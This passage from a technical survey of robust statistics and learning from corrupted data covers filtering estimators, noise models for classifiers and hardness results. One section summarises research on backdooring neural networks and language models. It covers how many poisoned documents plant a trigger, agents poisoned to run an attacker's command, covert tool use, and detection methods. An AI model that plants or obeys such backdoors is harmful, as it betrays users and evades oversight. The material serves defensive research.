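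Conversely, if k trusted points are enough to learn something from the untrusted data, an algorithm without trusted points can draw random groups of k points from the data and treat each group as trusted. If a fraction α of the data is good, about (1/α)^k groups are enough that one probably contains only good points. With 10% good data and k = 3, that gives a list of about 1,000 candidates.

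## Tests on simulated data, real data and poisoned training sets

Most of the guarantees so far leave out constants and assume many more data points than dimensions. Experiments show how the algorithms perform at realistic sizes and on non-Gaussian data.

### With plenty of data

Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first broad comparison in 2017. They mixed Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions with 10% outliers (η = 0.1). They used 10d/η² points, or 400,000 in 400 dimensions. The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the inliers alone. The errors of the sample mean, the geometric median and a rule that discards distant points grew with the dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues did much better than these three but slightly worse than the filter.

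The gap was wider for covariance estimation. With 5% outliers and up to 100 dimensions, the filter's error exceeded that of the clean data by about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues. Both methods use fourth moments, and memory limits prevented tests in higher dimensions.

The study also used real genetic data. An earlier analysis of 1,387 Europeans had shown that plotting people along the two directions in which their genomes vary most gives a recognisable map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial points, which destroyed the map. Discarding distant points did not restore the map, but the filter largely did. The filter also deleted some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and a filter cannot distinguish such a small genuine group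 from false data.

SEVER's original tests, from 2018, showed a less complete recovery. On a spam data set with 1% corruption, SEVER's test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without corruption. On a drug-design data set with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without corruption.

### With no more points than dimensions

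*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compares about a dozen estimators on much smaller samples. In its basic test, 10% of the data form a tight cluster as far from the true mean as a typical inlier. The table gives average errors in 500 dimensions and running times on a laptop.

| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
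|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Filter, adjusted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adjusted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Method of Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
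| Semidefinite programming, adjusted threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

Quantum entropy scoring, which Dong, Hopkins and Li introduced in 2019, works like the filter but scores each point along all the high-variance directions at once, instead of only along the top eigenvector.

No estimator is likely to do much better than the best ones here, because even the mean of the inliers has a typical error of √(500/450) ≈ 1.05 with 500 points, of which about 450 are inliers. With 200 points, the typical error is 1.67.

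The original filter stops only when the largest eigenvalue is below 1 + 3η log(1/η), or 1.69 at 10% corruption. Clean samples of 500 points exceed that threshold, so the filter kept deleting until few points remained. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is 6.0 for samples of this size. The cluster of outliers adds about 45 to the variance, so it still pushes the largest eigenvalue over the threshold. Outliers that leave the eigenvalue below the new threshold can move the mean by roughly 0.6, which is less than the sampling error.

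No estimator noticeably beat the plain mean on clean Gaussian data or when the adversary could only delete points. Deleting points moves the mean little and leaves no outliers to find.

The methods ranked differently on real data. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a branch of study. Four language models turned each use into an embedding, a list of 384 to 768 numbers that represents the word's meaning in context. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland embeddings from 400 points, up to 45% of which came from the other meaning. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the clean data. The filter failed badly, even with the adjusted threshold, because it assumes that clean data vary equally in every direction.

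Quantum entropy scoring rests on the same assumption, and it did much worse without an extra rule that stops it once the share of deleted points reaches twice the expected corruption. On image embeddings, the filter did poorly even when points far outnumbered dimensions, so a shortage of data was not the only problem.

Discarding the points farthest from a rough first estimate worked poorly on the Gaussian data but was among the best methods for the word "field". The contamination there was a second meaning of the word, which nobody had placed at a distance chosen to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an adversary.

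### Looking for poisoned examples in a network's features

Someone who poisons a training set may want the model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. This hidden rule is called a backdoor. To create one, the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label.

To respond to a backdoor trigger, a network has to represent it somewhere in its internal features. Among examples with the same label, the features of the poisoned ones should therefore differ from the rest in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Tran, Li and Madry used this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They trained a network on the suspect images, computed the top eigenvector of the features' covariance matrix for each label, removed the images that lay farthest along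 it and trained again. This eliminated the backdoor in most of their tests.

The test works only if the trigger adds more variance than the clean features already have. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first estimates the clean covariance robustly and rescales the features by it, which exposes poisoned examples that the original test misses. Training loss is another signal, because networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean examples have equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups exactly.

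*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a solvable model that helps to explain why the variance test can fail on raw inputs. The attacker shifts a fraction η of one class by a distance α and changes the labels, which adds variance in proportion to ηα². For a linear classifier, the attack's success depends on the same quantity, so an attack that works always adds detectable variance. For a model that learns its own features, success depends on ηα⁴. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many examples then needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong, and adds a tenth as much variance. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

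Inspecting examples one at a time can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the bad behaviour goes with the trigger rather than the task.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

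In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest poisoning experiment on language models up to that time. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

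The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

This is compatible with a theory in which the damage shrinks with η, because bounds like SEVER's concern average performance on clean data. For the largest models, √η is about 0.001, so such a bound would allow almost no harm there, and the backdoored models did behave normally when the trigger was absent. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nearly all the documents that do contain it are poisoned. The corruption rate that matters for the backdoor is therefore close to 100%, and more clean text does not lower it.

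A guarantee against backdoors would have to cover inputs that rarely appear in the clean data. No robust estimator can learn from the data how a model should behave on such inputs, so the guarantee would need an outside assumption, such as that an unfamiliar phrase should not change the model's behaviour much.

The corrupted fraction of the data, η, is still the natural parameter for overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with much higher rates of random corruption. The loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of η. A smooth training objective would give a power of 2, but the measured powers were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. In their simplified theory, the power depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. With one kind of heavy-tailed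 data, cutting η by a factor of 100 reduces the damage 100-fold when clean data are abundant but only tenfold when they are scarce. The reduction is smaller when clean data are scarce because a single poisoned example can then dominate a parameter that few clean examples affect.

*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but shows that the number needed depends on the behaviour being taught. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a model with 4 billion parameters use software tools secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

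*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent, a question that Souly and colleagues had left open. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the finished agent run an attacker's command. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 93%.

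With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only about 10%. In a single series of runs with that trigger, the rate fell from 20% to about 1% as the poisoned share of the text dropped from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. So 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour. Because the total amount of text was the same in all these runs, they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

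### Must large models be insecure?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. The part of their argument that concerns poisoning runs as follows:

1. Accurate models need more data than anyone can verify, so they learn from users, some of whom are malicious.
2. Accurate models also need a very large number of parameters, d.
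3. Honest users differ widely in what they write.
4. Training repeatedly averages vectors that come from the users, so secure training is at least as hard as secure mean estimation.
5. When honest users' vectors are long and varied, no estimator of their mean can be accurate in the worst case.

A short proof supports the last step. Suppose f of N users are malicious and every vector has length at most Δ. The algorithm receives N−f vectors at −Δ along some line and f vectors at +Δ. The malicious vectors could be the f at +Δ or f of those at −Δ. The honest mean differs by 2fΔ/(N−f) between these two cases, so any estimate must be off by at least half that amount in one of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to be about √d. With 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, this minimum error is about 1,000.

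The proof is correct, but the error of 1,000 is less serious than it sounds because the vectors have length one million. The relative error is one in a thousand, the same as the share of malicious users. The theorem does not show how much such an error would harm the model's predictions.

High dimension matters in the proof only because it allows long vectors. The proof also requires one honest user in a thousand to differ from the others by two million units in the same direction, which means a variance of about 4 billion along that line. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the filter's error is of order √η, or 0.03 here, whatever the dimension. But that guarantee requires about d/η data points, which is 10¹⁵ in this example, far more than the number of people on Earth. So the filter does not refute the argument either. Much depends on how strongly real users' vectors vary along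 shared directions, and on whether most of the variation lies in relatively few of them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They consider this unrealistic for language because people disagree about, for example, who the greatest tennis player is. But a language model predicts a probability for each possible continuation, so it can represent disagreement without taking a side. If everyone writes equally often about a subject, one malicious user in a thousand can shift those probabilities by only about 0.001. This argument fails for subjects that people rarely write about, because malicious users may write most of the text on them.

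El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion users write 10¹⁵ words of unverified text in a decade, compared with 10¹³ words in all books. Developers can filter this text without verifying all of it, and even a small verified sample can help to choose between candidate answers, as in the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues. Filtering still lets some poisoned text through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text in web comments would reach a training set.

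The argument linking training to mean estimation is a worst-case one too. Mean estimation is itself a learning task, so a method that secured every learning task would have to secure it, but a particular model could be easier to protect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients. The proof covers linear and logistic regression and relies on convexity, which neural networks lack.

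The backdoor experiments are better evidence of insecurity than the theorem. When 0.00016% of the data are poisoned, the theorem implies an unavoidable relative error of only about two in a million, yet the backdoor works. But developers can also add protection after training. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful command whatever the trigger was.

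El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point to a proof that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect. An attacker who can only supply data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the model has to learn this attacker's backdoor from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too. The defender would first have to obtain those examples, which is the problem the tests on network features are meant to solve.

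## Learning a classifier from corrupted examples

A classifier assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1, to each input, as a spam filter does with emails. In the standard theory, the true labels come from an unknown function, the target, which belongs to a known class of functions. The algorithm receives n labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis, a rule for labelling inputs. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a new, clean input.

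The most studied class of classifiers is halfspaces. A halfspace labels an input x according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. The label is +1 if w·x ≥ t and −1 otherwise, for some vector w and number t.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension of halfspaces in d dimensions is d+1. For a class of VC dimension V, V/α clean examples are enough to reach an error of α, up to logarithmic factors.

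### Five kinds of noise

Labels add new ways to corrupt data, and researchers use five main models.

| Model | What happens to the clean examples |
|---|---|
| Random label noise | Each label flips with probability exactly η |
| Massart noise | Each label flips with a probability that depends on the input and is at most η, which is below one half |
| Agnostic noise | The adversary fixes in advance a labelling that disagrees with the target with probability at most η |
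| Malicious noise | Each example falls into the adversary's hands with probability η, and the adversary may change both input and label |
| Nasty noise | The adversary sees the whole sample and replaces any fraction η of the examples |

Massart noise might arise if people labelled clear photographs correctly but got up to 10% of the blurred ones wrong. Every label would still be more likely right than wrong. An agnostic adversary with η = 0.1 can instead flip every label in a region containing 10% of the inputs.

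Random label noise is a special case of Massart noise. Agnostic and malicious adversaries can both imitate Massart noise, but neither can fully imitate the other, because the agnostic adversary cannot alter inputs and the malicious adversary cannot choose which examples it controls. A nasty adversary can imitate both, apart from random fluctuation in the number of corrupted examples.

### Why the best fit can err by 2η

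Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 examples, so η = 10%. The target function mislabels at most the 100 planted examples, so the ERM hypothesis also makes at most 100 mistakes on the corrupted data. But those mistakes may all fall on the 900 clean examples that remain, and the hypothesis may also mislabel the 100 clean examples that the adversary removed, which the algorithm never sees. It can therefore make up to 200 mistakes on the original sample, an error of 2η = 20%.

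If an adversary can corrupt 10% of the data, no algorithm that outputs a fixed labelling can guarantee an error below 20%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) recounts the proof, which comes from the 2002 paper that introduced nasty noise. The proof uses two functions that disagree on only one input, which makes up 20% of the data. Whichever function is the target, the adversary uses its 10% to flip half the labels at that input, so the algorithm receives the same even mixture of labels. Whichever label it chooses there, it is wrong on 20% of the data for one of the two functions.

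Against malicious noise, the same argument gives a smaller limit, because the adversary can add false copies of the input but cannot choose to remove true ones. If the input has probability p, its true copies make up (1−η)p of the data, and the adversary can match them with false copies when (1−η)p = η. The error of a fixed labelling can therefore be as high as p = η/(1−η), which is 11.1% at η = 0.1. ERM achieves this bound.

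### Randomised hypotheses

A hypothesis that tosses a coin at the disputed input would be wrong there half the time, whichever function is the target. Its expected error would be 10% instead of 20% under nasty noise, and 5.6% instead of 11.1% under malicious noise. In April 2026, Blanc determined how much randomness helps in general.

| Noise | Best error, fixed labelling | Best error, randomised | At η = 0.1 |
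|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η) | η/(2(1−η)) | 11.1% → 5.6% |
| Agnostic | 2η | η | 20% → 10% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% → 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | η | 20% → 10% |

These are worst-case limits for large samples. About V/α² examples are enough to come within α of the limits for malicious and nasty noise. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions with α = 0.01, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants. For malicious noise, a 1999 algorithm with a reasonable sample size had reduced the error only to 6/7 of that of a fixed labelling.

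The algorithm for malicious noise searches for a randomised hypothesis that satisfies a condition for every function c in the class. On the examples that c labels correctly, the hypothesis's expected number of mistakes must be at most half the number of examples that c gets wrong. The unknown target is one of these functions, so the condition holds for it. If 100 of 1,000 examples are false, the target gets at most 100 wrong, so the hypothesis makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 clean examples, which gives the 5.6% in the table.

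To find this hypothesis, the algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of functions from the class and repeats these steps:

1. To label an input, draw seven functions at random from the mixture and take their majority vote. In 3 cases out of 19, use a single function instead.
2. Use ERM, with suitable weights on the examples, to find the function c for which the hypothesis violates the condition most.
3. If the violation is small, stop. Otherwise add some of c to the mixture.

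The number of rounds is of order 1/α. The algorithm is therefore fast whenever ERM is.

Under nasty noise, the same hypothesis makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the remaining inliers. It may also mislabel all 100 examples that the adversary removed, so the total is at most 150 expected mistakes, an error rate of 3η/2.

An adversary can force this error if the algorithm has no information about how often each input should occur. Suppose the inputs include two common ones, A and B, each with probability 10%, and many rare ones. The adversary removes nearly all copies of A and leaves a few with the wrong label, so that A looks like one of the rare inputs. It uses the rest of its budget to plant copies of B with the wrong label, until B's labels are evenly split. The algorithm cannot distinguish A from the rare inputs, so it accepts A's wrong label, which adds 10% to its error. It can only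 guess B's label, which adds another 5% on average.

If the algorithm is given the input distribution, it can detect that A is missing. It can then limit its error to 10% by guessing at random on both inputs. For each function c, Blanc's general method calculates the minimum fraction of the data that the adversary must have altered if c is the target. For example, suppose 8% of the examples disagree with c, and another 15% agree with c but lie in a region where only 10% of clean inputs should fall. Examples of these two kinds make up 23% of the data but would make up only 10% of a clean sample labelled by c, so the adversary must have altered at least 13%. The method finds a hypothesis whose error against each c is at most the fraction calculated for that c. For the true target, this fraction is at most η, plus sampling error.

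The algorithm can use a clean sample of unlabelled inputs instead of exact knowledge of the distribution. That sample must be slightly larger than the labelled one, and somebody has to ensure that the adversary has not corrupted it.

Randomness matters most when the same input occurs many times. If no input is common, the algorithm can toss the coin once per input and keep the result, which gives a fixed labelling with nearly the same error. So the 2η limit for fixed labellings comes entirely from common inputs, whose labels an organisation could often check by hand.

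### Finding a good halfspace

These error rates give little information about running time. If a halfspace fits every example, a linear program can find one quickly. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. As with the Tukey median, however, this hardness result leaves open whether another method could find an accurate classifier. An algorithm for learning halfspaces may output any hypothesis, not only a halfspace.

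Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, shows that if certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than random guessing under agnostic noise when the inputs may have any distribution. This remains true even if the best halfspace has an error that tends to zero as the dimension grows. One such lattice problem is estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Modern cryptography often relies on the same assumption that these problems are hard.

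The proof uses data that look Gaussian but, along one secret direction, lie in thin, evenly spaced layers with alternating labels. A polynomial that changes sign between the central layers gets almost every label right, because few points lie far from the center. Treating each product of coordinates as a new coordinate turns this polynomial into a halfspace in a larger space, so a good halfspace exists. But any algorithm that did better than guessing would reveal the layers, and earlier work had shown that detecting them is as hard as solving lattice problems.

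Nasty noise is at least as hard to handle, so fast algorithms for halfspaces need either milder noise or some assumption about the inputs.

Gaussian inputs make the problem easier. Researchers then usually measure a hypothesis's error on the noisy labels and aim for OPT + α, where OPT is the error of the best halfspace on those labels. A known algorithm takes d^O(1/α²) time, which is polynomial in d for any fixed α. Tiegel shows that, under the same assumption, the exponent cannot be much smaller. If α is 0.1 and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is 100, so in 100 dimensions the algorithm would take about 10²⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run.

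*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives further evidence that learning is hard for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. It relies on Learning With Errors, the problem of telling whether a list of numbers is random or comes from slightly inaccurate linear equations, modulo some number, with a hidden solution.

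### Massart noise

Polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces to any accuracy despite random label noise. Whether halfspaces could also be learned efficiently under Massart noise, which looks almost as mild, was an open question from 1988. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), until shortly before then no known efficient algorithm could achieve even 49% error when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

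*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first such algorithm. For any input distribution, it reaches error η + α on the noisy labels in time polynomial in d and 1/α.

An error guarantee of about η can be much worse than the error of the best halfspace. Suppose 1% of photographs are blurred, labellers get 10% of these wrong, and all other labels are correct. The target halfspace then disagrees with only 0.1% of the labels. But η is the highest flipping probability at any input, which here is 10%, so the algorithm guarantees only that its error is at most about 10%.

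No fast algorithm is likely to do much better. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that if Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time to solve, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error below order η, even when OPT is almost as small as one over a power of d. The proof converts the equations of Learning With Errors into examples labelled by a halfspace with Massart noise, and converts random numbers into examples whose labels are independent of the inputs. A fast learner with an error well below η could therefore distinguish the equations from random numbers, which the assumption rules out. Earlier evidence covered only SQ algorithms.

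With Gaussian inputs, an algorithm can reach an error of OPT + α with a more moderate running time. For any fixed η below one half, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm that runs in time d^O(log(1/γ)), times a power of 1/α, where γ is the larger of α and the probability of the rarer label. If both labels are common, the exponent of d is a constant. If the rarer label has probability 1% and α = 0.01, log(1/γ) is 4.6, whereas the exponent 1/α² for agnostic noise is 10,000.

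Such results depend on the inputs being Gaussian. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) adds tests of this assumption, which Gaussian inputs pass with high probability. Such an algorithm either certifies its classifier or rejects the data, but it takes longer to run.

### Polynomials and filtering

The algorithm for agnostic noise with Gaussian inputs approximates the target by a polynomial p of low degree ℓ. It fits p to the labels y by minimising the average of |y − p(x)|, then predicts +1 wherever p(x) exceeds a threshold. Fitting p is a convex problem with about d^ℓ unknown coefficients. For halfspaces, a degree of order 1/α² is enough.

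The method fails if the adversary can also alter inputs, because polynomials grow quickly away from the centre. In one dimension, the cubic p(x) = 1.2x − 0.133x³ roughly approximates the sign of x for Gaussian inputs. It is 1.07 at x = 1 and 1.34 at x = 2, but −121 at x = 10. A single planted example at x = 10 with the label +1 therefore adds 122 to the total loss, as much as a hundred or more ordinary examples. Minimising the loss may then replace a good polynomial with one that fits a few false inputs.

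Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, solve this problem by filtering the inputs first. Since the target is always +1 or −1, the square of a good approximation p is close to 1 on most clean inputs, so p² − 1 has a small average size. The algorithm does not know p, so it checks every polynomial of degree 2ℓ at once, using a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs:

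1. Find the polynomial q with the largest average on the training data, among those whose average absolute value on the reference sample is very small. This is a convex problem.
2. If even this average is small, stop.
3. Otherwise choose a cut-off that |q| exceeds at least twice as often on the training data as on the reference sample.
4. Remove the training examples beyond the cut-off and return to step 1.

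This method extends the basic filter from squared distances to general polynomials. Clean inputs exceed the cut-off about as often as reference inputs do, so at most half of the removed examples are clean, apart from a small initial loss.

The algorithm then fits a polynomial to the remaining data, which gives a classifier with error at most 2η + α. Suppose the adversary replaced 100 of 1,000 examples and 40 of the outliers survive the filter. The classifier makes at most about 40 mistakes on the remaining data. It may also mislabel the inliers that the filter removed, of which there are at most about 60 because the filter removed 60 outliers, and the 100 original examples that the adversary replaced. The total is at most about 200 mistakes, or a fraction 2η of the 1,000 examples.

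The method works for any hypercontractive distribution. For these distributions, the average of a high power of a polynomial is bounded in terms of the polynomial's average absolute value, so rare huge values cannot dominate that average. Gaussians, log-concave distributions and independent random signs all qualify. The guarantee also covers richer classes, such as intersections of several halfspaces. A 2018 algorithm for these intersections is much faster in high dimensions, but its error is of order η^(1/11). Ignoring constants, η would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ for an error of 10%.

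*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, September 2026) lowered the error from 2η + α to η + α. Blanc had shown that this was possible when the input distribution is known, but had no efficient way to find the hypothesis. The new algorithm works in rounds. In each round, the majority vote over a mixture of candidate targets serves as the classifier. The algorithm then shifts the mixture towards a candidate for which the vote's error most exceeds the alteration calculated for that candidate. The final hypothesis uses the classifier from a round chosen at random. With enough rounds, the average error against each candidate, including the unknown target, is at most α above the alteration calculated for that candidate.

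One version calls ERM in each round. It takes on the order of 1/α⁴ rounds, but the constants in the proof bring the number to about 80 trillion for α = 0.1. A second version avoids ERM. It replaces the mixture with a polynomial, adjusts the coefficients with a gradient step, and filters the data again in each round with new weights. An earlier draft needed a stronger kind of polynomial approximation for this version, but the AI model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that ordinary ones are enough.

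For a single halfspace with Gaussian inputs, the new running time is d^Õ(1/α²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The 2025 exponent was of order 1/α⁸. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent falls from 100 million to 100. The new exponent nearly matches the one for agnostic noise, so corrupted inputs add little to the running time. Tiegel's lower bound doesn't automatically apply here, because it is for error measured against the noisy labels instead of the target. Some other classes take much less time to learn. For decision trees with s leaves and uniformly random ±1 inputs, the exponent is of order log(s/α), or about 7 for 100 leaves and α = 0.1.

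Klivans and colleagues also prove more generally that, if the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly random signs, any natural class that SQ algorithms can learn efficiently under agnostic noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise, although the exponent may be larger. For random signs, the proof uses a result from OpenAI's 2026 release of mathematical papers.

The 2025 filter can help even when most of the data are false, provided that the adversary only adds examples. Suppose the adversary adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones, and the best function in the class mislabels 50 of the 2,000. The 2025 algorithm then errs on at most about 50/1,000 = 5% of clean data. Unlike list-decodable mean estimation, it returns a single answer. But if the adversary copies every clean input with the opposite label, the best function mislabels 1,000 examples and the bound rises to 100%. The guarantee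 also requires one polynomial that lies entirely above the target and another entirely below it, with a small average gap between them. Some classes lack such polynomials.

### Malicious and nasty noise compared

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty one can choose which examples to replace. How much this matters for polynomial-time algorithms depends on whether they must work for every input distribution, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

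Malicious noise and nasty noise are nearly equivalent if the algorithm must work on every distribution. A nasty adversary removes some clean examples and plants false ones. Removing examples changes the distribution of the clean inputs, but their labels remain correct. The result resembles malicious noise on a slightly different distribution, which an algorithm that handles malicious noise on every distribution can also handle. If its error there is e, its error on the original distribution is at most (1−η)e + η, because the removed part has probability at most η. The full proof must also deal with an adversary that sees the sample, and uses the equivalence that Blanc and Valiant found.

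At η = 0.1, the best possible error under malicious noise is 11.1% for a fixed labelling and 5.6% for a randomised one. This conversion raises them to 20% and 15% under nasty noise. Both match the optimal rates for nasty noise, so no general conversion could add less error.

The argument fails for an algorithm designed for one particular distribution, because the algorithm may not work once the adversary has altered that distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can then differ by an arbitrarily large factor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For example, there is a class of functions on uniformly random ±1 inputs that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some constant rate, but that no polynomial-time algorithm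 can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate.

The proof uses an artificial class, whose learner exploits contradictory examples. If an input appears with both labels, at least one copy must be false, which reveals something about what the adversary did. A nasty adversary can prevent this by removing the true copy.

Many ordinary algorithms ignore such contradictions, meaning that their output does not change when the same input is added once with each label. This is true of any algorithm that uses the labels only through averages of g(x)·y for chosen functions g, because the two copies cancel. Against these algorithms, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one. For each example the nasty adversary would replace, the malicious adversary adds a copy with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the false example. An efficient algorithm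 of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate η can therefore be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error. If one-way functions exist, no conversion can guarantee a rate above η/2.

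## Evidence that some robust problems cannot be solved quickly

For many robust problems, the best fast algorithm does worse than the best slow one. On a corrupted Gaussian sample, for example, the filter's error is of order η√log(1/η), while the exponential-time algorithm that Diakonikolas and Kane describe reaches order η. Such a difference between what efficient algorithms achieve and what is possible with unlimited computing is called an information–computation gap. The gap may be in the error or in the amount of data needed to reach a given error.

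Such a gap might only mean that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. NP-hardness rarely settles the question when most of the data are random. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) illustrates this with a standard proof that translates logical puzzles into graphs. Even if the puzzle is random, the resulting graph has a very unnatural structure, so an algorithm could fail on all such graphs and still succeed on random ones. The hardness proofs for the Tukey median have the same weakness.

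Researchers therefore rely on two other kinds of evidence. They prove that a broad class of algorithms fails, or they show that a fast algorithm for the robust problem would also quickly solve another problem for which researchers have long sought a fast algorithm without finding one.

### Statistical queries

The most studied class of algorithms in robust estimation is statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced. An SQ algorithm chooses a function f with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of f over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, called the tolerance. For example, f could be 1 for points whose first coordinate is positive and 0 for all others. The algorithm never handles individual data points, and the oracle may return any value within the tolerance, including the least helpful one.

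With real data, an algorithm can answer a query by averaging f over a sample. The average of n values has a random error of about 1/√n, so reaching a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² data points, which is 10,000 for τ = 0.01 and 100 million for τ = 0.0001. Under a typical lower bound, an SQ algorithm needs either a huge number of queries, which means a long running time, or a tiny tolerance, which means a lot of data.

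These lower bounds rely on no unproven assumptions, but they cover only SQ algorithms. This broad class includes methods based on eigenvectors or moments, and many forms of local search. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) observed that every algorithm then known to have a non-trivial guarantee for the problems they studied, including the filter, was an SQ algorithm or easy to convert into one.

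### Hiding a direction

The same paper introduced a general way to construct hard problems:

1. Choose a distribution A on the line whose first m moments (the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^m) equal those of a standard Gaussian.
2. Choose a secret direction v in d dimensions.
3. Generate data whose component along v follows A and whose components in all perpendicular directions are independent standard Gaussians.
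4. Ask the algorithm to estimate something that depends on v.

To prove that a robust problem is hard, A must also be a distribution that an adversary could produce by corrupting clean data.

The first six moments of a standard Gaussian are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. A fair coin that gives −1 or +1 has moments 0, 1, 0 and 1, so it matches the first three. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has moments 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 9, so it matches five. In general, k well-chosen values can match 2k−1 moments. (The proof needs a smooth distribution, so it replaces each value with a narrow Gaussian and moves the values slightly inwards to keep the variance at 1.)

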